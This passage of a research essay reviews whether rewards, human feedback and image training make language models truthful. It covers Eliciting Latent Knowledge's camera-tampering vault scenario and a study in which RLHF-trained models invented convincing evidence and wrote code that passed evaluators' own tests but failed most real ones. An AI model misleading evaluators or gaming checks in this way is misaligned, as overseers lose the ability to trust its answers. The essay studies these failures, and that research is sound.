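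H = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts at Adam Kalai's birthday. The entropy was log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, the highest possible for three answers, so the method would have flagged those dates as unreliable. But a model trained only on biology textbooks from before 1956 might say every time that humans have 48 chromosomes, and the entropy would be zero even though the answer is wrong.

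Majority-vote rewards use the same variation for training. The model answers each question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. Suppose a model faces 100 yes-or-no questions. It is unsure about 80 of them, and each of its answers to those has a 70% chance of being right. On the other 20, it has learned a falsehood from its corpus, and each answer has a 10% chance of being right. If the model answers each question 11 times independently, the majority will be right as follows.

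| Questions | One answer right | Majority of 11 right |
|---|---|---|
| 80 with random errors | 70% | 92% |
| 20 with a learned falsehood | 10% | 0.03% |
| All 100 | 58% | 74% |

If training makes the model always give the majority answer, its accuracy rises from 58% to 74%, but it then almost never gives the right answer to the 20 questions on which it had learned a falsehood. Semantic entropy would also be misleading. It is about 0.47 bits for those 20 questions and 0.88 bits for the first group, so the falsehoods would look like the more reliable answers.

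The evidence that rewarding agreement improves models is also hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues note that several studies train models to give less varied answers, mostly using Qwen models and mostly on mathematics and code. They also cite a finding that even random rewards raise Qwen models' scores on some benchmarks, so an improvement doesn't necessarily show that the reward was informative.

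A majority vote is not always the best way to use a model's knowledge. In the comparison with ICM, the GPT-4o labels came from a majority vote over ten answers. Models trained on them were less accurate on every task than models trained on ICM's labels, although GPT-4o had been trained extensively on human labels. The gap was largest on TruthfulQA.

Peer prediction replaces repeated answers from one model with answers from several. Rewarding agreement alone would encourage every model to say "yes" to everything. One simple scheme avoids this by rewarding two models for how often their answers to the same question match, minus how often their answers to different questions match. Two models that always say "yes" then get a reward of 1 − 1 = 0.

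Suppose half of the correct answers are "yes", and two models are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors that are equally likely whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no". They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Their answers to different questions agree 50% of the time, so the models score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

Now suppose both models repeat a single source that is also right 80% of the time. They always agree on the same question, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, even though they are no more accurate than before. If one model corrected all the source's errors, it would agree with the other only 80% of the time, and its score would fall to 0.3.

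*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* uses a more sophisticated score that rewards honesty, but honesty can't correct a false belief that all the models share. Using models from different developers helps only where their errors differ, and developers train their models on much of the same text.

### Why consistency works as well as it does

Consistency training can succeed because pretraining has already made truth prominent in the model's activations. Burns and colleagues found that they could drop the consistency loss and still do almost as well. They took the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations for each question and found the direction in which these differences varied most. Classifying answers along this direction gave 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for the full method, contrast-consistent search. In some cases, the full method needed only a single pair of texts.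 Farquhar and colleagues later showed that the two methods give the same answers more often than their accuracy alone would explain.

Logical rules also play a supporting role in ICM. When Wen and colleagues removed them, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. The rules were essential for predicting which of two responses people would prefer, because without them the algorithm almost always gave every claim the same label. The rules prevent useless solutions like this, but ICM finds the right labels mostly through mutual predictability, which depends on concepts the model already has. That dependence would also explain why ICM fell moderately short of training on correct labels with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but matched it with a 70-billion-parameter one.

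Truth could become prominent because false statements may tend to appear together, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' toy world. Another reason is that facts affect what happens next in a text, whatever the people in it believe. Suppose some children in a story expect to find cookies in the kitchen, but their father has already eaten them. To predict what the children will find, a model has to represent that the cookies are gone as well as what the children believe.

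A model can also predict many kinds of text efficiently by starting from a single account of the world. Even fantasies and lies usually change only a few things, and in most of them water is still wet. This gives truth an advantage over the beliefs of any one character or group, which help with prediction only when that character or group is involved. But the model builds its account of the world from the corpus, so an error that no text contradicts has the same advantage.

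Labels from outside the model can still help. Wen and colleagues compared reward models trained on 5,000 pairs of responses, labeled either by ICM or by humans. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, ICM's labels worked slightly better. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the human labels worked better on average. On two especially hard test sets, one of them in mathematics, most of the reward models were close to chance, but the version of Claude 4 Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels was right 66% of the time.

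## Do human labels point to the truth or to what people believe?

Human labels make a model more truthful when the labellers know the answer, but when they are mistaken, training rewards whatever they believe, as expected under Prediction 5. Training on human approval can also make people's judgements worse. Developers can reward a model for admitting what it doesn't know, which reduces guessing but is unlikely to correct falsehoods the model sincerely believes.

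### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that runs the machinery of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then looks for actions whose predicted footage people would approve of.

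Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. A plan might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The footage would look fine, but the predictor would need information about the tampering to predict it. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report information it has in cases like this, where people can't see it for themselves.

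The obvious approach is to add a "reporter" that answers questions using the predictor's internal workings, and to train it on scenarios where people can tell what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

- The direct translator reads the answer off what the predictor has inferred. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, this reporter finds the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault.
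- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage, and gives that answer.

Suppose people label 1,000 scenarios and get 50 of them wrong. If the predictor understands every scenario, the direct translator matches 950 labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000. If the labellers correct their 50 mistakes, both reporters match all 1,000 and get the same reward, which is the best the direct translator can do against the human simulator.

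In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that they would make significant progress on the problem by the end of 2022. Five years later it was still open, and other researchers proved new impossibility theorems about it.

### What the reward leaves open

This problem resembles indeterminate reference, except that opening the vault can settle it. Putnam's permutation changes what the words in "the diamond is in the vault" refer to but preserves the sentence's truth value, so opening the vault would not reveal which meaning is right. The two reporters may be talking about the same diamond, but they give different answers after someone has tampered with the camera, and opening the vault shows which answer was correct.

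The SmartVault case also differs from the case of two worlds that produce the same text, where the learner lacks the evidence to tell the worlds apart. The SmartVault's predictor has the evidence, and because it learns from cameras, it also has some of the sensory contact that text-only models lack. But its training signal fits "say what is so" and "say what a person would conclude" equally well, so even a model with perfect grounding could learn the wrong one.

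Reference does matter if the model's concepts don't match ours. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) assume that each question picks out one variable, and that the model and its developers have the same variables in mind. They acknowledge that without this assumption, an honest answer is hard even to define. A question might concern something with no counterpart in the model's picture of the world.

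### What feedback can guarantee

Friedl and colleagues represent the world as a network of variables that influence one another. Developers can base their feedback only on the variables they observe. In one example, a model answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The station doesn't measure sunshine, so the developers can't grade answers about it, although the model may be able to infer sunshine from the other measurements.

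One paper defines an honest answer as one that gives the value the model considers most probable. It proves that for a sufficiently capable model with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the true ones. So where developers can check the truth, rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones.

The other two theorems concern questions that developers can't always judge correctly. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every model that earns the maximum reward tells the evaluator what the evaluator already believes. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because no model can predict them. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor any of the equally successful models may still produce the one that simulates the evaluator.

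The first of these theorems is about perfect maximisers. A real model could remain a direct translator and give up a little reward, 5% in the example above. The second assumes that the training method favours no solution over another, but real training does favour some. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that direct translation would be the most natural solution, since the predictor has already learned to interpret the scene. One could argue the opposite for a language model. Pretraining has given it a lot of practice at predicting what people would say, so a human simulator might need very little extra learning.

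### Misconceptions that labellers can correct

*TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced the benchmark of common misconceptions on which consistency training did so well. The benchmark tests for "imitative falsehoods", which a model produces because people often write them. When they answered without seeing examples, the large models of 2021 were much less truthful than humans, and the paper predicted that making models bigger probably wouldn't solve the problem.

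In the experiments on Internal Coherence Maximization, training on correct labels did much more to solve it. This fits Prediction 5, because the labels came from people who were better informed than the writers of much of the corpus. But every question in *TruthfulQA* is backed by published sources, so a model could get full marks by simulating a well-read person, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two reporters. The paper also notes that a high score doesn't imply that a model will be truthful in a specialised field.

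### Feedback that rewards persuasion

A better test needs questions whose answers the researchers know but the people giving feedback often get wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

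They trained the reading model in two ways. One reward model was trained to imitate people who had judged answers to such questions without a time limit, and the other to imitate the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. A pilot study had found that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

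They then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. The training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' judgements a great deal.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
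|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of such answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after the training. They tried at least as hard as before, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards.

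The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it invented afterwards was more convincing, such as precise statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing. Before training, it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, but its arguments for wrong answers later became more consistent. Training also made programs harder to read and more likely to pass the kind of tests people write. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator thought of but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

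When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the problem came from what the training rewarded, not from reinforcement learning in general.

This goes further than Prediction 5, which treats the labellers' mistakes as fixed, because here the training produced new ones. Evaluators with more time might have done better, but haste probably doesn't explain most of the damage, since the reward model behind the largest rise in errors was trained on judgements from people with no time limit. The reward model copied those judgements imperfectly, so the trained model could exploit its flaws as well as theirs.

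The experiment doesn't show that the models knew the right answers and hid them. They had only about 7 billion parameters and may have argued well for bad guesses. Wen and colleagues tried a kind of probe that had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on their own model. That model may have had no internal record of its errors, or the probe may have been too crude, since it was built from a single question about whether the AI was helpful.

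### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers most want truthful answers to questions that nobody can check. They can't label those, so they hope that a model trained on easy questions will also answer hard ones truthfully. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge code from an engineer's labels, all of them correct. The model is then given code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. The questions "Is this code correct?" and "Would the engineer call this code correct?" fit the training labels equally well but have different answers for the new code.

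Some of Poulis and colleagues' probes carried over well to new kinds of statement and others didn't, while the probes that Canavan and colleagues trained on easy questions were unreliable. These probes read a model's activations, but a model that is itself trained to answer easy questions might generalise better or worse than a probe does.

Much depends on how a model stores what different speakers know. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes three possibilities for a model that can answer as either a truthful or an untruthful character. The model might represent each character's knowledge only when that character is present. It might always represent the truthful character's knowledge, so that researchers could read the truth even while the untruthful character was speaking. Or it might represent one central character, usually truthful, and adjust that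 character's knowledge to suit whoever is speaking. Training on easy questions has the best chance of working if the truthful character's knowledge is always represented. Lampinen and colleagues' staged debate is discouraging because the truth signal reversed with each change of speaker.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes instead that developers vary the quality of oversight during training and tell the model which level applies. Users would then ask the model to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the model already has the relevant knowledge and the method only has to elicit it. This could work for mistakes that better evaluators avoid, because those mistakes would disappear as oversight improved during training, but it would not correct mistakes that evaluators make at every level. In 1950, a careless student and a careful professor would both have said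 that humans have 48 chromosomes, so a model extrapolating from their answers would also have answered 48.

Researchers could also look for anomalies in how a model arrives at its predictions, instead of relying on answers. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the SmartVault work, aims to use such anomalies to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay from a prediction that it will only appear to stay.

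### Rewarding "I don't know"

Human feedback can also discourage a model from admitting ignorance. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn that preference. A plausible made-up answer may then get a higher reward than "I don't know". Tests that mark answers only as right or wrong have a similar effect.

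Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more tests for invented answers won't fix this while the best-known benchmarks continue to reward guessing. They want those benchmarks to change their scoring. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. A model with a probability *p* of being right expects *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* points from answering, so it should answer only if

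*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should answer if it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of 3 points, it should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

A reward for abstaining works similarly. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.4, a model maximizes its expected score by answering when its answer has more than a 40% chance of being correct. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested such rewards in reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

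One can also reward a model for reporting how sure it is. In 1950, Glenn Brier proposed a way to score weather forecasts that gives the forecaster no reason to exaggerate. If a model states a probability *p* that its answer is correct, it pays a penalty of (1 − *p*)² when the grader marks the answer correct and *p*² when the grader marks it wrong. If the model believes the chance of a "correct" mark is *q*, its expected penalty is

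*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

This is lowest when *p* = *q*, so the model scores best by reporting its real estimate of *q*, the probability that the grader will mark the answer correct. A model that assigned a low probability to the figure of 48 chromosomes, but predicted with certainty that its graders would accept it, would score best by expressing complete confidence. The scoring therefore rewards honest reporting about the world only where the graders' marks are right.

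### Lies, bluffs and sincere mistakes

The argument about missing evidence leads to a specific prediction about honesty training. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, all its guesses are wrong, and the training then works perfectly.

| What the model believes | Questions | False statements before training | False statements after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, which it states | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| The truth, but it states a falsehood that the user prefers | 10 | 10 | 0 |
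| Nothing definite, so it guesses | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| A falsehood, with confidence | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The training removes 30 of the 40 false statements. The other 10 remain because the model believes them. They may do more harm than before, since a user who has seen the model answer "I don't know" 20 times has good reason to trust it when it sounds sure.

Rewarding a model for admitting errors in its earlier answers has the same limit. It can expose cases where the model presented a guess as fact, because the model has some sign that it was guessing. It doesn't help when the model is confident in a false answer, because the model then has no sign of an error to admit.

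Checking a model's answers against an answer key partly solves this problem. If a model gives 100 answers with full confidence and 10 turn out to be wrong, training can lower its confidence on questions of that kind to 90%. Its confidence then roughly matches how often it is right, but doesn't show which answers are wrong. If the training also corrects the particular mistakes, the answer key has supplied the missing facts, and the method has become truthfulness training. Neither the adjusted confidence nor the corrections account for mistakes that are also in the answer key.

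Slocum and colleagues' work on implanted falsehoods supports the prediction indirectly. Their models mostly kept asserting the false claims when told in a prompt that their recent training had included something untrue. But an instruction is much weaker than training. Researchers could test the prediction directly by implanting a falsehood, training the model to be honest on unrelated questions, and then asking about the falsehood again.

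### How often leading models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark AA-Omniscience in November 2025 to measure guessing. At the time, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. The current version has 3,000 questions, which models answer from memory in their own words. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. A model that always declined when it didn't know would score 0%.

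The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Month in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October | 50% |
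| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |

A lack of evidence can't easily explain differences this large between models that learned from much of the same text. The rate can also change quickly. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the rate fell from 92% to 51% with no loss of accuracy when OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in September, then rose again in GPT-6.2 Astra. How much a model bluffs seems to depend heavily on its developers' choices, as one would expect if rewards for guessing are a major cause.

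The rate is the share of the questions a model didn't get right that it answered wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the other 42% and amounts to fewer than 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Argon gave fewer wrong answers, about 2 per 100 questions, but only 48 right ones. The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. In September, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, at 1%.

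Other tests give very different numbers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, and later the same day as 2%.

Artificial Analysis has also done something close to what Kalai and colleagues recommended, by penalizing wrong guesses in a widely watched ranking. Under its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of a model's overall score, and avoiding wrong answers makes up another 5%. With these weights, a model with Carbon's results would gain from one more guess only if that guess had more than about a 58% chance of being right.

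The figures don't separate guesses from sincere mistakes, which is their main weakness as evidence about the objection. An invented date and a firmly believed wrong date each count as one wrong answer. Carbon's remaining errors could be mostly bluffs, which better training might remove, or mostly false beliefs, which honesty training would not correct. Semantic entropy could help tell them apart, but measuring it takes several answers to the same question, and the benchmark collects only one.

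## Does training on images make models more truthful?

Training on images has done little to make models more truthful about things that pictures don't show, which fits Prediction 6. It has also helped little with questions about how things look, which is harder to reconcile with the prediction. But both findings are tentative, because researchers can rarely compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on images.

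### A gain on a test of misconceptions

A vision-language model takes images as well as text. Developers usually build one by adding an image encoder and a connector to an existing language model. The encoder turns a picture into vectors, and the connector translates those vectors into the form in which the language model receives words. Developers then train the parts to work together.

Tu, Zhao and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in *Sight Beyond Text* (2023). They first trained the connector on 595,000 captioned images, then trained both the connector and the language model on 80,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises about images. They then removed the encoder and connector and tested the language model on text questions from TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions. The table compares the resulting model with the standard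 chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained on more than a million human annotations.

| Model | Picks the correct answer | Probability given to true answers | Writes a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 25.2% | 38.9% | 32.3% |
| Llama 2, base, tuned on images | 32.1% | 46.0% | 37.9% |
| Llama 2, chat | 29.5% | 44.6% | 43.3% |
| Llama 2, chat, tuned on images | 29.4% | 44.6% | 44.6% |

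The image-tuned base model beat the chat model on both multiple-choice measures, but not when the models had to write their own answers. This tuning changed only a small set of added parameters. When Tu and colleagues tuned all the parameters instead, the image-tuned model scored below the chat model on all three measures. Vicuna, a chat model built on the original LLaMA, got much worse after image tuning. Its score on the second multiple-choice measure fell from 47.0% to 35.8%.

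To find out what the images contributed, Tu and colleagues trained models on the same instructions without the pictures. Adding the pictures raised scores by an average of only 2.5 percentage points across the tests of truthfulness and ethics. They concluded that the quality of the instructions explained most of the gain, though they pointed out that the text describes real images. A base model has not been trained to answer questions, so many kinds of instruction might have helped it.

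A later experiment also suggests that the images mattered little. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) concentrated the training of two vision-language models on material for which the image was informative. The models' visual grounding improved, but their TruthfulQA scores barely moved, from 45.86 to 46.01 in one and from 46.53 to 46.42 in the other. This fits Prediction 6, because a photograph could settle few TruthfulQA questions. A photograph can't show, for example, whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

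### Questions about how things look

Under prediction 6, training on images should also help with the facts that images are relevant to. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 30 models with more than 1,700 questions about the senses. All the questions were in text, so models with and without visual training could answer them.

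Most of the questions were multiple choice with four options. Some were about sight, such as what shape you get by folding a rectangle so that its top and bottom edges meet. Others were about hearing, touch, taste or smell, such as which fruit has the roughest skin. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, compared with 86% for people. Four of the vision-language models had a close text-only counterpart.

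| Text-only model → vision-language model | Questions about sight | Questions about other senses |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B → LLaVA 1.6 | 32.6% → 35.3% | 52.4% → 57.6% |
| Mistral 7B → LLaVA 1.6 | 31.4% → 35.9% | 71.9% → 70.0% |
| Qwen2 7B → Qwen2-VL 7B | 39.9% → 41.7% | 73.1% → 74.3% |
| Qwen2 72B → Qwen2-VL 72B | 52.8% → 54.5% | 86.3% → 87.5% |

Yang and colleagues saw no clear advantage for visual training, which raised overall accuracy by only 2.32 points on average. The gain was a little larger on questions about sight (2.7 points) than on questions about the other senses (1.4 points), which is the direction Prediction 6 requires. Model size had a much larger effect. Among the text-only Qwen2 models trained to follow instructions, the 72-billion-parameter version beat the 7-billion-parameter version by 17 points on the questions about sight.

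The remaining questions tested the models' word vectors. Each gave a word such as "small", a synonym and an antonym, and a model passed if its vector for the word was closer to the synonym's vector than to the antonym's. BERT, a text-only model, scored highest overall, at 72.2%. But on words for visual properties, CLIP, which learns from captioned images, scored highest, with 75.4% to BERT's 70.4%. There was no text-only version of CLIP to compare it with, so its training on images may not be the reason.

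These results count against Prediction 6, but less than they seem to. Many of the hardest questions required a model to transform a shape in its "imagination", not just know what it looks like. One question was which way the bottom part of a 3 opens if you cut the figure in half horizontally. Claude answered "up" instead of "left", although it had surely processed many images and descriptions of a 3. Yang and colleagues suspect that a model trained on still pictures with captions learns little about how things move and change.

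Training on text sometimes improved accuracy more than training on images had. When Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini, which already accepted images, on some of the multiple-choice questions, its accuracy on others rose from 58% to 79%. The same training didn't significantly improve the Qwen2 models' accuracy.

For comparison, people blind from birth can learn a good deal about shape, texture and size from language and inference, but find it much harder than sighted people to sort animals by colour, according to research that Yang and colleagues cite. Writers may seldom mention a familiar animal's colour because most readers have seen the animal. The fairest test of what images add would use facts like these, which are easy to see but rarely written down.

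### Having knowledge and using it

A model can make a false statement because it lacks a fact or because it fails to use one it has. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) separated these two possibilities in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, using seven pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a text-only model and a vision-language model built on it.

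Researchers turned photographs into written descriptions and asked models about them using more general words. If a description mentioned a dog, a question might ask whether the scene contained any mammals. A model got credit only if it also answered correctly when the question was repeated with each of four wrong categories, such as fruit. In six of the seven pairs of models, the vision-language model did better than the other model, even though it saw no pictures during the test.

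The advantage doesn't seem to come from pictures teaching the vision-language model more about which things are mammals. When Qin and colleagues asked directly whether a cat is an animal or a vehicle, the two models in most pairs scored about the same. The two models' word vectors also arranged the categories almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. The models differed in how they represented whole questions. In the pair the researchers examined most closely, the vision-language model more cleanly separated questions with a matching category from questions with a wrong one. It also did best on categories whose members look alike.

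*Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found a similar effect on a task where a model retrieves an item from a text. After training on images, a model's accuracy on unfamiliar versions of the task rose from 37.2% to 69.5%. The text-only model had relied almost entirely on where items appeared, a shortcut that training on images helped correct.

In both cases, images improved a model's answers without giving it new facts about the world. This complicates Prediction 6, which is about the evidence that a channel supplies. Training on images may make a model more truthful even about subjects the images contain no information about, because the model gets better at using what it has read. A large gain in truthfulness about legal history, for example, would not show that the images contained information about legal history.

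Conversely, a model can recognise something in a picture but not connect it to what it has read. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, asked seven vision-language models about things such as Stonehenge. One version of each question named the thing, and the other showed its picture and referred only to "the image". They kept a question only if the model could identify the thing in the picture and could answer when given both the name and the picture. They also dropped questions the model could answer from a meaningless image, since it must have been guessing from the wording.

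The models answered 84.7% of the questions correctly from the name and 42.1% from the picture. On simple arithmetic, they were right 98.7% of the time when the question was written out as "5 + 17", but only 31.3% of the time when it asked for "the digit in the image + 17" and showed a handwritten digit. A probe on one model's activations could detect these failures with more than 92% accuracy.

Harnad proposed grounding words in the ability to pick things out by sight. These models could pick out Stonehenge and knew facts about it, but often couldn't connect the two. The models are old, and the largest was GPT-4V, but the problem may persist. *A failure of Imagination* (October 2026) reports that vision-language models fail to use their visual representations when they work on text, and that further training on their own outputs can help.

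### How closely models match human concepts

The best evidence that images change what a model learns comes from Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales were about emotion or how easy a thing is to imagine. Others were about the senses, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it, or about movements of body parts. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images.

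All four models matched people best on the scales that didn't involve the senses or movement. The models with visual training matched people better than the others did on scales related to vision. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reported that the correlation with human ratings of visual experience was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. Across all 18 scales, the more closely a scale was related to vision, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5. The pattern weakened when touch or another sense replaced vision as the reference point, so GPT-4 doesn't seem to have improved evenly across all the scales.

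Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcomed the study as a way to separate what people learn from language from what they learn through the senses. But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, few of them public. GPT-4 also came in both a text-only version and one that accepted images. On four of the six senses, GPT-4's ratings agreed with people's at least as closely as people agree with one another. Gemini's didn't on any of the six, so visual training alone evidently wasn't enough to reach that level.

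A model's low score may also reflect how it uses the rating scale. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which training models on some of the human ratings substantially improved their other ratings. The models improved using example ratings, which are text, without sensory experience.

In *The Grounding Gap*, however, text-only versions of Qwen3 matched human ratings of nouns better than vision-language versions did. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (May 2026) had models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, touch, emotion and morality. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, the correlation with human ratings was 0.703 for the text-only version and 0.517 for the vision-language version. For the 4-billion-parameter models, the correlations were 0.507 and 0.457.

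They also gave the models abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked what came to mind. People often mentioned feelings and other inner states, while the models relied more on word associations. Visual training didn't close this gap either. Chlapanis and colleagues call the comparison "suggestive rather than causal", because the Qwen3 versions may differ in other parts of their training. It seems unlikely that image training by itself made the 8-billion-parameter model so much worse at rating words.

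These results all measure how closely a model's concepts resemble people's, which isn't the same as truthfulness. A model could rate the smell of flowers exactly as people do and still give the wrong year for a volcanic eruption.

### Why a fair comparison is difficult

Most vision-language models begin as text-only models trained on a large part of the web. Most of what they learn about the world comes from that text, and comparatively little training on images follows. Experiments on these models therefore can't show what a model would learn if it had images from the start. According to Chlapanis and colleagues, the leading models are now built to handle several kinds of input from the start, but they have no text-only counterparts to compare them with.

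Further training can also damage a model's existing abilities, which could hide a benefit from the images. When Tu and colleagues adjusted all the parameters of the original LLaMA, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about a passage fell from 75.1% to 47.5%. Qin and colleagues note that earlier studies more often found that such training harmed performance on text than that it helped.

High scores on visual tests don't prove that a model has learned from visual input. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) found that text-only models could answer about 39% to 45% of the questions in video benchmarks. With no video available, they did as well as vision-language models or better. Larger vision-language models scored higher, but most of the improvement remained when researchers removed the video.

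A fair test would train two models from scratch on the same text, giving one pictures and the other only detailed written descriptions of those pictures. The researchers would decide beforehand which questions a picture could help with, and include some about colours and shapes that people rarely write down. Prediction 6 would pass if the model with pictures did better only on the questions a picture could help with. No one has run this test on a large model.

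### What a picture leaves open

The two-world argument would still apply to a model that made perfect use of its images. The model could use them to distinguish some worlds that would produce the same text, but not worlds that would also produce the same images.

A photograph records the light that reached a camera, and many different events can produce the same light. A picture of a politician shaking hands with a gangster could show a real meeting, two actors on a film set, or two strangers at a charity dinner. An image generator can also produce the picture without any handshake.

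How much a picture supports a claim depends on how likely the picture would be if the claim were false. Suppose there is a 90% chance of finding a photograph of a railway station under water if it flooded, and only a 1% chance if it didn't, because fakes are rare. Finding the photograph then multiplies the odds of a flood by 90. If image generators raise the 1% to 30%, the same photograph multiplies the odds by only 3. Ten copies of one fake are no more evidence than one copy, just as ten people repeating one witness's story are no more evidence than that witness.

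Genuine pictures can mislead too, because a picture seldom shows where or when someone took it. A model learns that from the caption. If someone posts a real photograph of an old flood and says it happened last week, the model learns the wrong date. So training on captioned images still relies on testimony, and an error that every caption repeats is as hard to detect as one that every book repeats.

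One clear advantage of pictures over text is that they record details nobody chose to report. A writer describes what seemed important, but a photograph of a street also captures the shadows, the car models and the posters on the wall, any of which could contradict the caption. The rival to the two-world argument holds that falsehoods leave traces a capable model can find, and this is therefore more plausible for photographs than for prose. But a model has to look for these traces and judge them well, which Gemini 3 failed to do when it rejected the current date.

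### Do pictures connect words to things?

Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that training on images resolves the other complaint, that a model's words refer to nothing. They argue that learning from images is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, and they use CLIP as their example.

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Training adjusts both on batches of captioned pictures so that each picture's vector is close to its own caption's vector and far from the others. CLIP can then pick the best caption for a new picture. The training rewards it for matching pictures with captions, not for being right about anything outside them. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this matching as a limited form of sensory grounding because it ties vectors for words only to vectors for pictures. They think a text-only model has a better claim than CLIP to refer to things in the world if people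 have rewarded it for accuracy.

The contrast may be too sharp. Detecting dogs helps CLIP match pictures of dogs with captions about dogs. By the reasoning Coelho Mollo and Millière apply to board games, training might therefore give CLIP the function of detecting dogs. They could reply that training treats a wrong caption as correct if it came with the picture, but human feedback has the same weakness when raters reward a false answer.

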